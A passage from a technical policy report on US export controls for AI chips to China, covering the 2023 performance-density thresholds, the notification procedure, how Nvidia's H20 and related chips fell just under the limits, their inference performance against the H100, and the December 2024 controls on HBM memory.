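Standard lithography machines can print a die of up to about 858 square millimeters in one exposure. A chip with a total processing performance just under 2,400 can therefore fall outside the entry with a single large die, while a chip just under 4,800 would need at least four. For most companies, this makes 2,400 the practical limit for data-center chips they can sell to China without notifying BIS.

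Buyers can still combine weaker chips, but they need more of them. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes four chips with a TPP just under 4,800, seven just under 2,400 or ten just under 1,600. Each extra chip needs its own memory, packaging and connections. Putting several chips on one circuit board can also bring them over a threshold, because exporters still have to add up the parts at the highest level of assembly, which according to CSET can be a whole board. For example, two chips on one board, each with a TPP of 2,399 and an area of 800 square millimeters, would have a combined TPP of 4,798 and an unchanged density of 3.0. The board would fall under b.1, and a third chip would bring it under a.1.

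The density test penalizes efficient designs. Suppose two companies each make a chip with a TPP of 2,300. One uses an older process and needs 760 square millimeters, so its chip has a density of 3.0 and can be exported freely. The other uses a newer process and needs half the area, so its chip has a density of 6.1, and BIS will presumably refuse a license. Both chips offer the same computing performance, and the second probably uses less electricity.

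BIS intended some of this difference, since efficient chips are the easiest to use in large numbers. But it gives chipmakers a reason to waste silicon. The H100 has a density of about 19.5. If Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic units, cutting the TPP to 2,399, the die would still measure 814 square millimeters. The density would then be 2.9, and the chip would need no license under 3A090. A 123-square-millimeter die with the same TPP would have the H100's original density and fall under a.2.

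Getting an H100 below 2,400 requires cutting its processing performance by 85 percent. The rest of the chip can stay the same, including the circuits that connect it to its memory and to other chips. Nvidia later took this approach with the H20. Large dies often have manufacturing defects, and chipmakers routinely switch off the faulty parts, so disabling units wastes less than it might seem to.

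A designer who starts from scratch can use the extra area for memory. Memory circuits on a logic die count toward the applicable area, so a large on-chip cache lowers the performance density and reduces how often the chip has to fetch data from outside. The rule therefore encourages designs with more memory relative to arithmetic, which are not necessarily worse chips.

### Gaming cards and the data-center test

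A note to 3A090 excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers, regardless of performance density. Non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the same notification procedure as for the lower tier.

The regulation does not define a data center. CSET says that BIS and companies' lawyers consider whether the chip has features specific to data centers, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and whether the maker's press releases or data sheets promote it for data centers. The table shows the results for four Nvidia products, using dense rates from the company's specifications. The RTX 4090D figure is an estimate that scales the RTX 4090's rate to the smaller number of active units.

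| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | For data centers? | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | License under a.1 and a.2 |
| L40S | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | Yes | License under a.1 and a.2 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Notification |
| RTX 4090D | About 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | No | Outside 3A090 |

The L40S had passed the 2022 test because it communicates only through its server connection, at 64 gigabytes a second. Once BIS removed the interconnect limit, the chip's total processing performance (TPP) alone was enough to require a license. Reducing its TPP to just under 4,800 would not have avoided the requirement, because its performance density would still have been above 5.92. A data-center chip with a die of this size falls outside the entry only if its TPP is below about 1,950, a third of the L40S's.

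The RTX 4090 uses the same die design as the L40S, but Nvidia sells it to gamers, so its exporters can use the notification procedure. In December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D in China with about 11 percent of the RTX 4090's arithmetic units switched off, which brings its TPP just below 4,800 and takes it out of 3A090. If Nvidia marketed the same card for data centers, it would fall under a.2.

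This exposes a weakness in the test, which depends on the maker's intentions even though the buyer decides where the card is used. A Chinese company can put gaming cards into servers, though the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 48 on the L40S. BIS acknowledged the risk by requiring notification for the fastest gaming cards, which it said would give it more visibility into shipments and help prevent misuse.

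BIS added the exclusion so that the new limits would not cover more and more non-data-center chips over time. The exclusion prevents this for the density limits, which more chips would otherwise reach because density rises with each new manufacturing process. But the ceiling of 4,800 is fixed, so faster generations of gaming cards will cross it unless BIS raises it.

### The notification procedure

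BIS called the procedure License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC. It covers data-center chips in the lower tier and gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping one to China. The exporter lists the chip's TPP and density, the buyer, the quantity and the expected use, and attaches a data sheet or other document that shows how the maker markets the chip. BIS reviews the notification with other agencies and tells the exporter within 25 days whether the exception applies or a license application is required.

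On paper, this is much less strict than the treatment of the upper tier, but the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that an eligible chip will not necessarily be cleared for export. The agency may require a license because of the type of chip, the quantity, the buyer or the intended use. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips for the same reason. CSET describes the procedure as an expedited license whose review standard is unknown.

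The notification process is also a poor fit for gaming cards. Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. But gaming cards usually reach buyers through distributors and shops, so the exporter does not know who will own them. A clearance also applies only to the exporter that requested it, so another company selling the same card has to notify BIS separately. These conditions gave Nvidia a good reason to make a card that needed no notification.

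BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 additional license applications, which suggests that it saw NAC as the main channel for chips near the limits. But BIS officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had received only 66 applications since the procedure began in October 2023, according to GAO's December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

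The low number suggests that few companies built their China business around the lower tier. Before spending years on a design, a chipmaker needs to know that it can sell the chip, and under NAC it gets an answer only 25 days before shipment, for one buyer at a time. Designing a chip that stays outside 3A090 gives the company much more certainty. The low number does not show that BIS refused most requests, since one notification can cover several shipments to the same buyer and the original estimate may have been a guess.

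### The April 2024 corrections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on April 4, left the TPP and performance density limits unchanged but corrected many related provisions.

The October rule extended the chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that Chinese companies would obtain chips through those countries. NAC covered all of these destinations, but exporters had to notify BIS only for some. The corrections limited NAC to exports that need a notification and created a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for those that don't.

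From April 2024, exporters also had to notify BIS of exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chip was going. In 2023, CSET had given the example of an RTX 4090 going to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu, which then required neither a license nor a notification.

The corrections introduced case-by-case review of license applications for lower-tier chips and for chips that are not for data centers, under the rules on end uses and on the activities of US persons. BIS described these chips as less sensitive products that do not warrant a presumption of denial.

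Another correction filled a gap in entry 4A090, where BIS had accidentally left the paragraph for computers with lower-tier chips blank. That entry therefore didn't cover servers built around those chips, even though the chips themselves were on the list. BIS had already told exporters in December to proceed as if the paragraph existed.

One mistake made some powerful computers easier to export. Certain computers already needed a license for nearly every country except Canada. In October 2023, BIS created separate paragraphs for those that also contained a 3A090 chip, but applied only the newer controls, which covered fewer countries. Adding an advanced AI chip to such a computer could therefore remove the license requirement for many destinations, including close US allies. The corrections restored the older controls.

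### Objections from industry

Companies had complained since 2022 that only a few specialists could understand the rules, and that smaller firms would either break them by accident or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rules were so difficult, but cited the simpler formula in 3A090 as a response. The formula is easier to apply, but the four regions, the data-center test and the notification procedure add complications. The April corrections show that BIS itself had trouble keeping the provisions consistent.

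*SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024) lists objections from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, including several that BIS had not yet answered. One was the lack of a definition of "data center". The group proposed defining it as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data and has a minimum amount of computing power. Without a minimum, it is hard to classify a chip for a small server that a factory or hospital might keep on site to run AI software. The association wanted BIS to distinguish such uses from the large shared facilities where companies train models.

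In October 2023, BIS had invited suggestions for identifying chips that are not for data centers. The association also requested an exclusion for mass-market chips. Companies could easily apply this exclusion because it depends on how they sell the product, but it would also likely exempt the RTX 4090, one of the cards whose shipments BIS specifically wanted to monitor.

For NAC, the association asked for a formal review process with a right of appeal when BIS demands a license. It also wanted bulk authorizations, and reports after shipment instead of notifications beforehand. Exporters had particular trouble stating a quantity, which BIS considers in its decision, because customers often buy a few samples before deciding on a larger order. The April corrections allowed exporters to estimate future sales, but the association still wanted to know whether the estimate should cover six months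 or two years.

The association's broadest concern was the line between complying with a threshold and evading it. In its April replies to comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned a company against restructuring its supply chain to avoid a license requirement. The warning concerned chipmaking equipment, but the association feared that BIS might start to treat ordinary business planning as a violation. The association argued that the law forbids acts with "intent to evade" and that BIS had historically applied this to deception and other illegitimate conduct. It asked BIS to withdraw the statements or propose a clear definition. The distinction between compliance and evasion also protects a company that openly designs a chip to fall just below a limit.

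According to CSET, factories that make chips for other companies have no technology for screening incoming designs for TPP and performance density, and mostly rely on what their customers tell them. BIS gave them a simpler warning sign, requiring them to investigate before proceeding if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

### What remained of the interconnect limit

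The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave inconsistent accounts of whether it had removed the limit. One commenter asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the 2022 rule's term for interconnect bandwidth. BIS replied, under Topic 21, that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN [Export Control Classification Number] 3A090". The revised entry does not contain the parameter, and the press release lists its removal as one of the main changes.

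The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft. BIS later admitted a similar mistake, in which staff deleted a fourth note to 3A090 before publication but left references to it in the rule. Exporters must follow the text of the entry, so the reply does not affect which chips need a license.

The low-level entry still includes a transfer-rate test, with a limit of 150 gigabytes a second in paragraph 3A991.p, but that entry generally does not require a license for China.

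BIS also remained interested in restricting communication instead of the chips themselves. In the same rule, it asked companies to propose technical ways to let a group of chips work together but keep it from joining a larger system. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely among themselves, but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. Each chip might use a cryptographic key, stored in tamper-proof hardware, to prove that it belonged to the group. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products from 3A090, since they would allow small and medium-sized training runs but not the largest ones.

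That limit would have been 600 times lower than the one BIS had just removed, and it would have applied where a large cluster most needs communication. But BIS was only asking for ideas. Under the rule that took effect in November 2023, a data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and a large enough die could have links as fast as the H100's and memory of any speed.

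## How did the H20 pass the 2023 tests and keep its memory bandwidth?

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of such a chip about a week before the revised rule took effect. They expected three products for China, the H20, the L20 and the L2, to enter mass production within a month. Each is just below a different limit.

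### Three chips just under the limits

The Tom's Hardware article *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* took its specifications from a reseller's listings. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on running language models on mixed hardware, lists the same 16-bit rates as the article for the H20 and L20. The table applies the 2023 formulas to these rates, which exclude sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
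|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | Not needed | Not needed | TPP of 1,600 |

Chiao (2023) notes in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that a TPP of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H20 is 1.3 percent below that. If its arithmetic had been slightly faster, paragraph b.1 would have covered it.

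The H20 also needed a large die. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its performance density (TPP divided by die area) had to stay below 3.2, which required a die larger than 740 square millimeters. Nvidia used the H100's die, which measures 814 square millimeters, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market*.

The L20 uses the AD102 die, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The RTX 4090 and the L40S use the same die. The density limit explains the L20's TPP much better than the TPP threshold of 4,800, which Guru3D says Nvidia adjusted the chip to meet. On a 609-square-millimeter die, a density of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of 1,949. The L20's TPP is 2 percent below that and less than half of 4,800. The L2 avoids all four tests because its TPP is under 1,600.

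Nvidia reduced only the computing performance of the L20, which has a third of the L40S's TPP but the same 48 gigabytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth of 864 gigabytes a second.

### What Nvidia kept from the H100

The H20 lost even more arithmetic than the L20, and its memory improved.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 990 | 15% |
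| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 119% |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The H20's memory capacity and bandwidth are both about a fifth higher than the H100's, which is what Nvidia would get by adding a sixth memory stack to the H100's five. The 2023 rule limited neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to limit either.

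*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that, with 8-bit numbers, the two limits of the roofline model meet at 74 operations per byte for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. Below 74, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is faster. Above about 590, arithmetic limits both, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. In between, arithmetic limits the H20 and memory bandwidth limits the H100. Liu puts decode for a batch of 64 requests at about 11 operations per byte in one large model, and prefill at around 1,000.

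### A 70-billion-parameter model on each chip

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and stores each in 8 bits. Its weights take 70 gigabytes and fit on either chip.

Single-user decode takes one full read of the weights per token, so memory bandwidth sets the upper bound:

- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second

In prefill, arithmetic sets the bound. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations:

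- H20: 296 trillion ÷ 140 billion = about 2,110 tokens per second
- H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 140 billion = about 14,140 tokens per second

Which chip finishes a request first depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the H20 needs 4.7 seconds for prefill and 8.8 for decode, a total of 13.5. The H100 needs 0.7 and 10.4, or 11.2 in total. For the same prompt and an answer of 5,000 tokens, the H20 takes about 92 seconds and the H100 about 105.

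The H20 takes 0.40 milliseconds longer to process each prompt token but 3.4 milliseconds less to generate each answer token. It therefore finishes sooner when the answer is longer than about 12 percent of the prompt. This comparison is for serving one user at a time, which is an expensive way to run a data center.

### Batches, long contexts and model designs

Users in a batch share the weight reads but not the arithmetic. The next table extends the example, ignoring the key-value cache.

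| Users at once | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,250 |

The H20's throughput stops rising at 37 simultaneous users, when the chip reaches its arithmetic limit. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its throughput keeps rising until 295.

The cache has the opposite effect, because users can't share it. This comparison assumes an eight-chip machine of each kind, with as many users as its memory can hold. It also assumes that the cache needs 0.164 megabytes per token of context, that attention (the part of the model that reads the cache) performs 16 operations per byte, and that communication takes no time.

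| Context per user (tokens) | Users, H20 | Users, H100 | Tokens per second, H20 | Tokens per second, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 532 | 434 | 14,700 | 18,200 |
| 32,000 | 133 | 108 | 5,500 | 4,500 |

With contexts of 8,000 tokens, so many users fit in memory at once that arithmetic slows the H20s down. With 32,000 tokens, fewer users fit, so both machines spend each step reading memory and the H20s lead again.

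Mixture-of-experts models also help the H20. A large batch uses nearly all of the experts, so the chips must read nearly all of the weights, but each token needs arithmetic from only a few experts. Liu calculates the batch size above which arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, limits the H20. Counting only the weights, it rises from 37 requests for a dense model to about 670 for a mixture-of-experts model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Including attention at 8,000-token contexts lowers the latter to about 225.

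Whether sixteen H20s can reach the point where arithmetic takes longer than memory reading depends on how they store the cache. In the first layout Liu examines, every chip stores a full copy, and memory runs out at about 70 requests, which may be too few to reach that point. A second layout divides the cache among the chips and has room for 644 requests. If Liu's figures for a batch of 64 are scaled up to 644, each step takes about 30 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of memory reading, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

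The design of a model's attention matters as much. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), the Chinese AI company StepFun calculates that DeepSeek-V3's attention performs 512 operations for each byte of cache it reads, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B performs 32. The H20's balance point of 74 lies between the two. DeepSeek compressed its cache in a way that requires more arithmetic, which suits an H800, while Qwen's larger cache and lighter arithmetic suit an H20.

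StepFun converted this into costs, using rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800 and assuming that both chips always run at full speed. With 8,000-token contexts, a million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 would cost 16.4 cents on H20s and 6.8 cents on H800s. Qwen3-235B would instead be cheaper on H20s, at 7.5 cents compared with 14.3 cents on H800s.

### What operators measured

Real systems fall short of these bounds. On an H20 cluster, Liu measured 81 percent of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89 percent of the 8-bit arithmetic rate. At those rates, the single-user bound for the 70-billion-parameter model drops from 57 tokens a second to 46. Software delays reduce the speed further. Liu cites tests of other fast chips in which single-user decode reached only 27 percent of the calculated bound.

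The most detailed H20 results come from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. In *Together with SGLang* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which shares DeepSeek-V3's design, on one eight-chip machine for prefill and two for decode, with 4,096-token prompts. The nearest H100 counterpart is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which used 96 chips and 2,000-token prompts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the average decode rate of DeepSeek's H800 service, which groups 144 chips. The table divides the results by the number of chips.

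| Chip | Prompt tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,060 | 710 |
| H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| H800 | Not given | 1,850 |

The H100 produced nearly four times as much output per chip as the H20 in the phase where the H20 has the better specifications. Some of the difference comes from the test setups. The H100 test used shorter prompts and spread the experts over more chips, so each chip had fewer to store and read. But the H100's lead is consistent with the calculations above, because the batches were large and DeepSeek's attention needs a lot of arithmetic.

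In prefill, the H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the H20, about half the advantage its specifications suggest. At two operations per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, the H20s used about 52 percent of their peak 8-bit rate and the H100s about 24 percent. The H20's peak rate is low enough that engineers can keep its arithmetic units busy.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the H20's arithmetic capacity limited its output as batches grew. Increasing the requests per chip by 50 percent, from 32 to 48, raised output by only 6 percent, from 675 to 714 tokens a second. The same limit appeared with speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. This requires extra arithmetic but fewer memory reads. Predicting more tokens ahead raised output by 21 percent at one request per chip but lowered it by 18 percent at 32.

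LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that eight H20s, in a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory each, generated up to 271 tokens a second for a single user from a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The best reported figure for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, was 383.7. That is only 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed in the formats used. Prefill, the step that processes the prompt, took far more hardware. Four machines with eight H20s apiece together took 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of a million tokens.

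In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-2.5-32B, a smaller model without experts, in 16-bit form on eight H20s, with no limit on response times. They report peaks of 6,400 output tokens a second at 8,000-token contexts, 5,820 at 32,000 and 5,130 at 64,000.

The first figure is about a third of what the arithmetic would allow for decode alone, which is plausible because the chips also had to process the prompts. The other two look too high. By StepFun's count, a similar Qwen model reads 4.3 gigabytes of 8-bit cache per token at 32,000 tokens, or 8.6 gigabytes at 16 bits. Generating 5,820 tokens a second would then require reading 50 terabytes a second, but eight H20s can read only 32. So most requests in the test were probably much shorter than the stated context length.

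Operators can also give the H20 only the work that suits it. The *MegaScale-Infer* experiments used H20s for attention and L40S chips for the experts, which need more arithmetic. For the same hardware cost, this setup produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM serving software did on H20s alone. Part of the gain came from MegaScale-Infer's software, since it also outperformed TensorRT-LLM when both ran on identical chips.

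### Sales and reasoning models

Chinese companies were slow to buy Nvidia's new export chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, but sales still grew. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates 2024 production at about 1 million H20s. At the paper's average price of $12,000, these would be worth $12 billion, which is consistent with the $12 billion to $15 billion that heise online gives for Nvidia's total sales in China that year.

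In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. The orders rose as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models. According to Heise online, buyers also expected the new US administration to restrict the chip, so some may have been stocking up. The US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* argues that these models moved much of the progress in AI from training to inference, the running of a trained model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an H20 takes about 175 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Prefill takes less than half a second of that, so the chip's weakness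 at prefill hardly matters for such a request.

Training now involves decode work too, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a problem. The developer then adjusts the model's weights according to the results. An H20 can generate the attempts while other chips calculate the adjustments.

### A serious gap or a weak chip?

ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US controls focused on training hardware and overlooked inference. The Institute for Progress agrees and says the H20 is 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference. It took the figure from Patel and colleagues, who published it before the H20 entered mass production. The figure is close to the H20's 19 percent lead in memory bandwidth, and it is about right for single users and for long contexts with light attention. It is wrong for DeepSeek's models in large batches, where the published results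 show the H100 is much faster.

The think tank also describes the $16 billion order as more than six times the size of Colossus, the AI company xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, which was then the largest in the world. This comparison counts each H20 as equal to an H100. The order's 1.33 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, or roughly one Colossus, and about 1.6 million H100s in memory bandwidth, or about eight times Colossus.

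*U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump that the H20 was inferior to the company's best chips. Huang also argued that banning it would help Chinese competitors. The article says the H20 has only 28 percent less processing power than the H100, but the specifications show 85 percent less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later version of the H100.

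For training, Huang's description is fair. In DeepSeek-V3's training run, each of the 2,048 H800s averaged more operations per second than an H20's theoretical 8-bit maximum. Repeating the run in the same time, at the same share of peak performance, would take about 13,700 H20s. At StepFun's rental prices, each operation costs 2.7 times as much on an H20 as on an H800.

But 13,700 chips are less than 2 percent of the H20s that Nvidia made in 2024. A company with enough money could therefore have used that many for a large training run, and their full-speed NVLink would have made them easier to combine than H800s.

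For inference, price matters more than the speed of a single chip. At StepFun's rental prices, the H20s in the Ant Group test produced 890 tokens a second for each dollar of hourly rent, and DeepSeek's H800s produced 925. *MegaScale-Infer* puts the purchase price of an H20 at 35 percent of an H800's, and at that ratio the H20 would produce about 10 percent more tokens per dollar. These calculations leave out electricity, space and the differences between the two services. Even so, a Chinese company that served DeepSeek's models on H20s paid about as much per token as one that used the restricted H800, and with a model like Qwen3 it may have paid less.

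Huang's point about competitors is harder to judge from specifications. StepFun lists the weakest version of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which is nearly twice the H20's arithmetic speed but only 40 percent of its bandwidth. Nvidia was therefore offering Chinese buyers the memory bandwidth that their domestic alternative lacked. That bandwidth made the H20 both a strong competitor to Huawei and a valuable addition to China's computing capacity.

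The Institute for Progress also argued that many of these sales were already illegal under the separate controls on supercomputers. Besides the 64-bit limit, those controls cover systems that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute calculated that 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit in about 15,300 cubic feet.

This count uses the H20's rate of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, a reduced-precision format. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion, a company would need about 4,500 chips. Both numbers are small compared with an order of 1.3 million, but the rule depends on how a buyer arranges the chips, which Nvidia could not tell from the order.

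The think tank proposed two ways to restrict the H20 based on its specifications. BIS could add a limit on memory bandwidth to the existing limits on TPP and density, or it could restrict any data-center chip packaged with memory stacks that would need a license if sold separately. BIS had controlled separate stacks since December 2024, but the ones inside an H20 could still be exported without a license.

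## How did the rules come to limit memory stacks and chip production?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), released on December 2, brought separate memory stacks under 3A090. Its new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM shipped before it is packaged with a processor. Six weeks later, a second rule required chip factories to treat advanced logic chips as restricted unless they had reliable evidence to the contrary. Both rules largely targeted Chinese-designed AI chips, which depended on foreign suppliers for memory and often for manufacturing.

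### Why restrict memory?

BIS noted that almost all AI chips for advanced data centers use HBM, and that Chinese-designed chips relied on imported stacks. Restricting exports of these stacks would therefore slow China's efforts to produce such chips itself.

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. To reach the Korean companies, BIS applied the same kind of foreign direct product rule that had stopped TSMC from making restricted chips for Chinese customers.

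Under 3A090.c, a supplier needs a license to ship HBM to China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. If the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are elsewhere, BIS presumes approval, which protects foreign companies with factories in China. The notification procedure for lower-tier chips does not apply to loose HBM, because BIS feared that buyers would divert the stacks into AI chips.

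### Memory bandwidth density

The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

The area presumably means the footprint, so adding layers to a stack doesn't increase it. If the stack is in its own package, exporters use the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards, so a custom design isn't exempt.

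BIS chose a density limit for much the same reason as it had for processors. Suppose the limit were instead a total of 800 gigabytes a second per stack. A manufacturer could replace a stack that delivers 819 with two half-size stacks that deliver about 410 each. The buyer would get the same bandwidth from the same area, and neither stack would need a license. BIS expected this substitution to cost little. A density limit prevents it because the smaller stacks have the same bandwidth per unit of area as the original.

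The next table applies the formula to four generations of HBM. Each stack has 1,024 data pins, so its bandwidth in gigabytes a second is 1,024 times the rate per pin in gigabits a second, divided by eight. Typical rates for the four generations are 2, 3.6, 6.4 and 9.2 gigabits a second. Footprints vary by manufacturer and generation, so the table uses an assumed area of 110 square millimeters for all four. It also gives the area at which each stack's bandwidth per square millimeter would fall to the limit.

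| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 110 mm² | Area at a density of 2 (mm²) | Area at a density of 3.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.3 | 128 | 78 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 4.2 | 230 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 7.4 | 410 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 1,178 | 10.7 | 589 | 357 |

Only HBM2 is close to the limit of 2. The other generations would need footprints more than twice the assumed size to fall below it, so their exact dimensions matter little. BIS said that every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit.

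Ordinary memory falls far below the limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A DDR5 chip with eight data pins, each running at 6.4 gigabits a second, delivers 6.4 gigabytes a second, so it would exceed the limit only if it were smaller than 3.2 square millimeters. A graphics memory chip that delivers 80 gigabytes a second would have to be smaller than 40 square millimeters. The threshold therefore separates HBM from the memory in computers and gaming cards, regardless of the product's intended use.

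As the rule is worded, a supplier could lower a stack's density by putting it in an oversized package. An HBM3 stack in a package of 410 square millimeters or more would no longer exceed the threshold of 2. The larger package would be harder to place close to a processor, where HBM needs to be to achieve its bandwidth, but a buyer might be able to remove the stack.

### The exception below 3.3

BIS created a license exception, also called HBM, for stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. At the assumed footprint, the exception covers HBM2 and excludes every later generation. Faster versions of HBM2 deliver 307 gigabytes a second and would qualify only if their footprint were larger than 93 square millimeters.

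The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country and have no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. For shipments to China, the company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the supplier, which then ships it straight to the site that will package it with the processor. BIS excluded distributors, most other intermediaries, and packaging at any Chinese facility that produces advanced chips.

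A packaging site run by an American or allied company can send the finished chips to the designer, but must confirm this in writing to the producer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the memory exporter, which counts the stacks inside before sending the chips on. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before continuing. For example, if it ships 100,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 98,500, it must account for the missing 1,500 or report them to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy.

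The finished chip must also stay below the processor limits in 3A090, except in some cases under a temporary license. So a Chinese designer could still buy older HBM for a chip below those limits, as long as the supplier could trace every stack. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year.

### Why did the H20's memory stay outside?

The note to 3A090.c excludes a package that contains both HBM and a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. 3A090.c still covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves only as a control interface, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by adding a simple controller.

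The H20 is a processor, so the exclusion applies. If its 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth come from six stacks, each stack delivers about 667 gigabytes a second. Each covers 110 square millimeters, so its bandwidth density is 6.1 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, three times the limit. BIS would presumably have refused to license those six stacks for a Chinese chip designer. Once Nvidia had packaged them with the H20's processor, exporters had to classify the product by its processing performance and performance density, and the H20 passed both tests.

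The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the existing controls on the larger product were "sufficient to address the export control concerns" about the memory inside it. This is true of the H100, which needs a license anyway, but not of the H20. Another note kept the memory limits from applying indirectly to larger products, such as servers, by stating that the 3A090.c parameters do not determine how exporters classify them.

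The exclusion makes more sense if the only aim was to hold back Chinese chip designers. Memory bonded to an Nvidia processor is of little use to Huawei unless someone removes it. But a Chinese data center operator who wants to run language models needs bandwidth, regardless of who designed the processor. At six stacks each, the estimated 1 million H20s made in 2024 would have contained about 6 million stacks.

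### New parameters for DRAM factories

Restricting imports gives Chinese companies a reason to make HBM at home. HBM consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual working memory of computers, so BIS also changed how it decides which Chinese DRAM factories count as advanced. Suppliers need a license to send American equipment and other controlled goods to an advanced factory, and the rules limit how US citizens and companies can help it.

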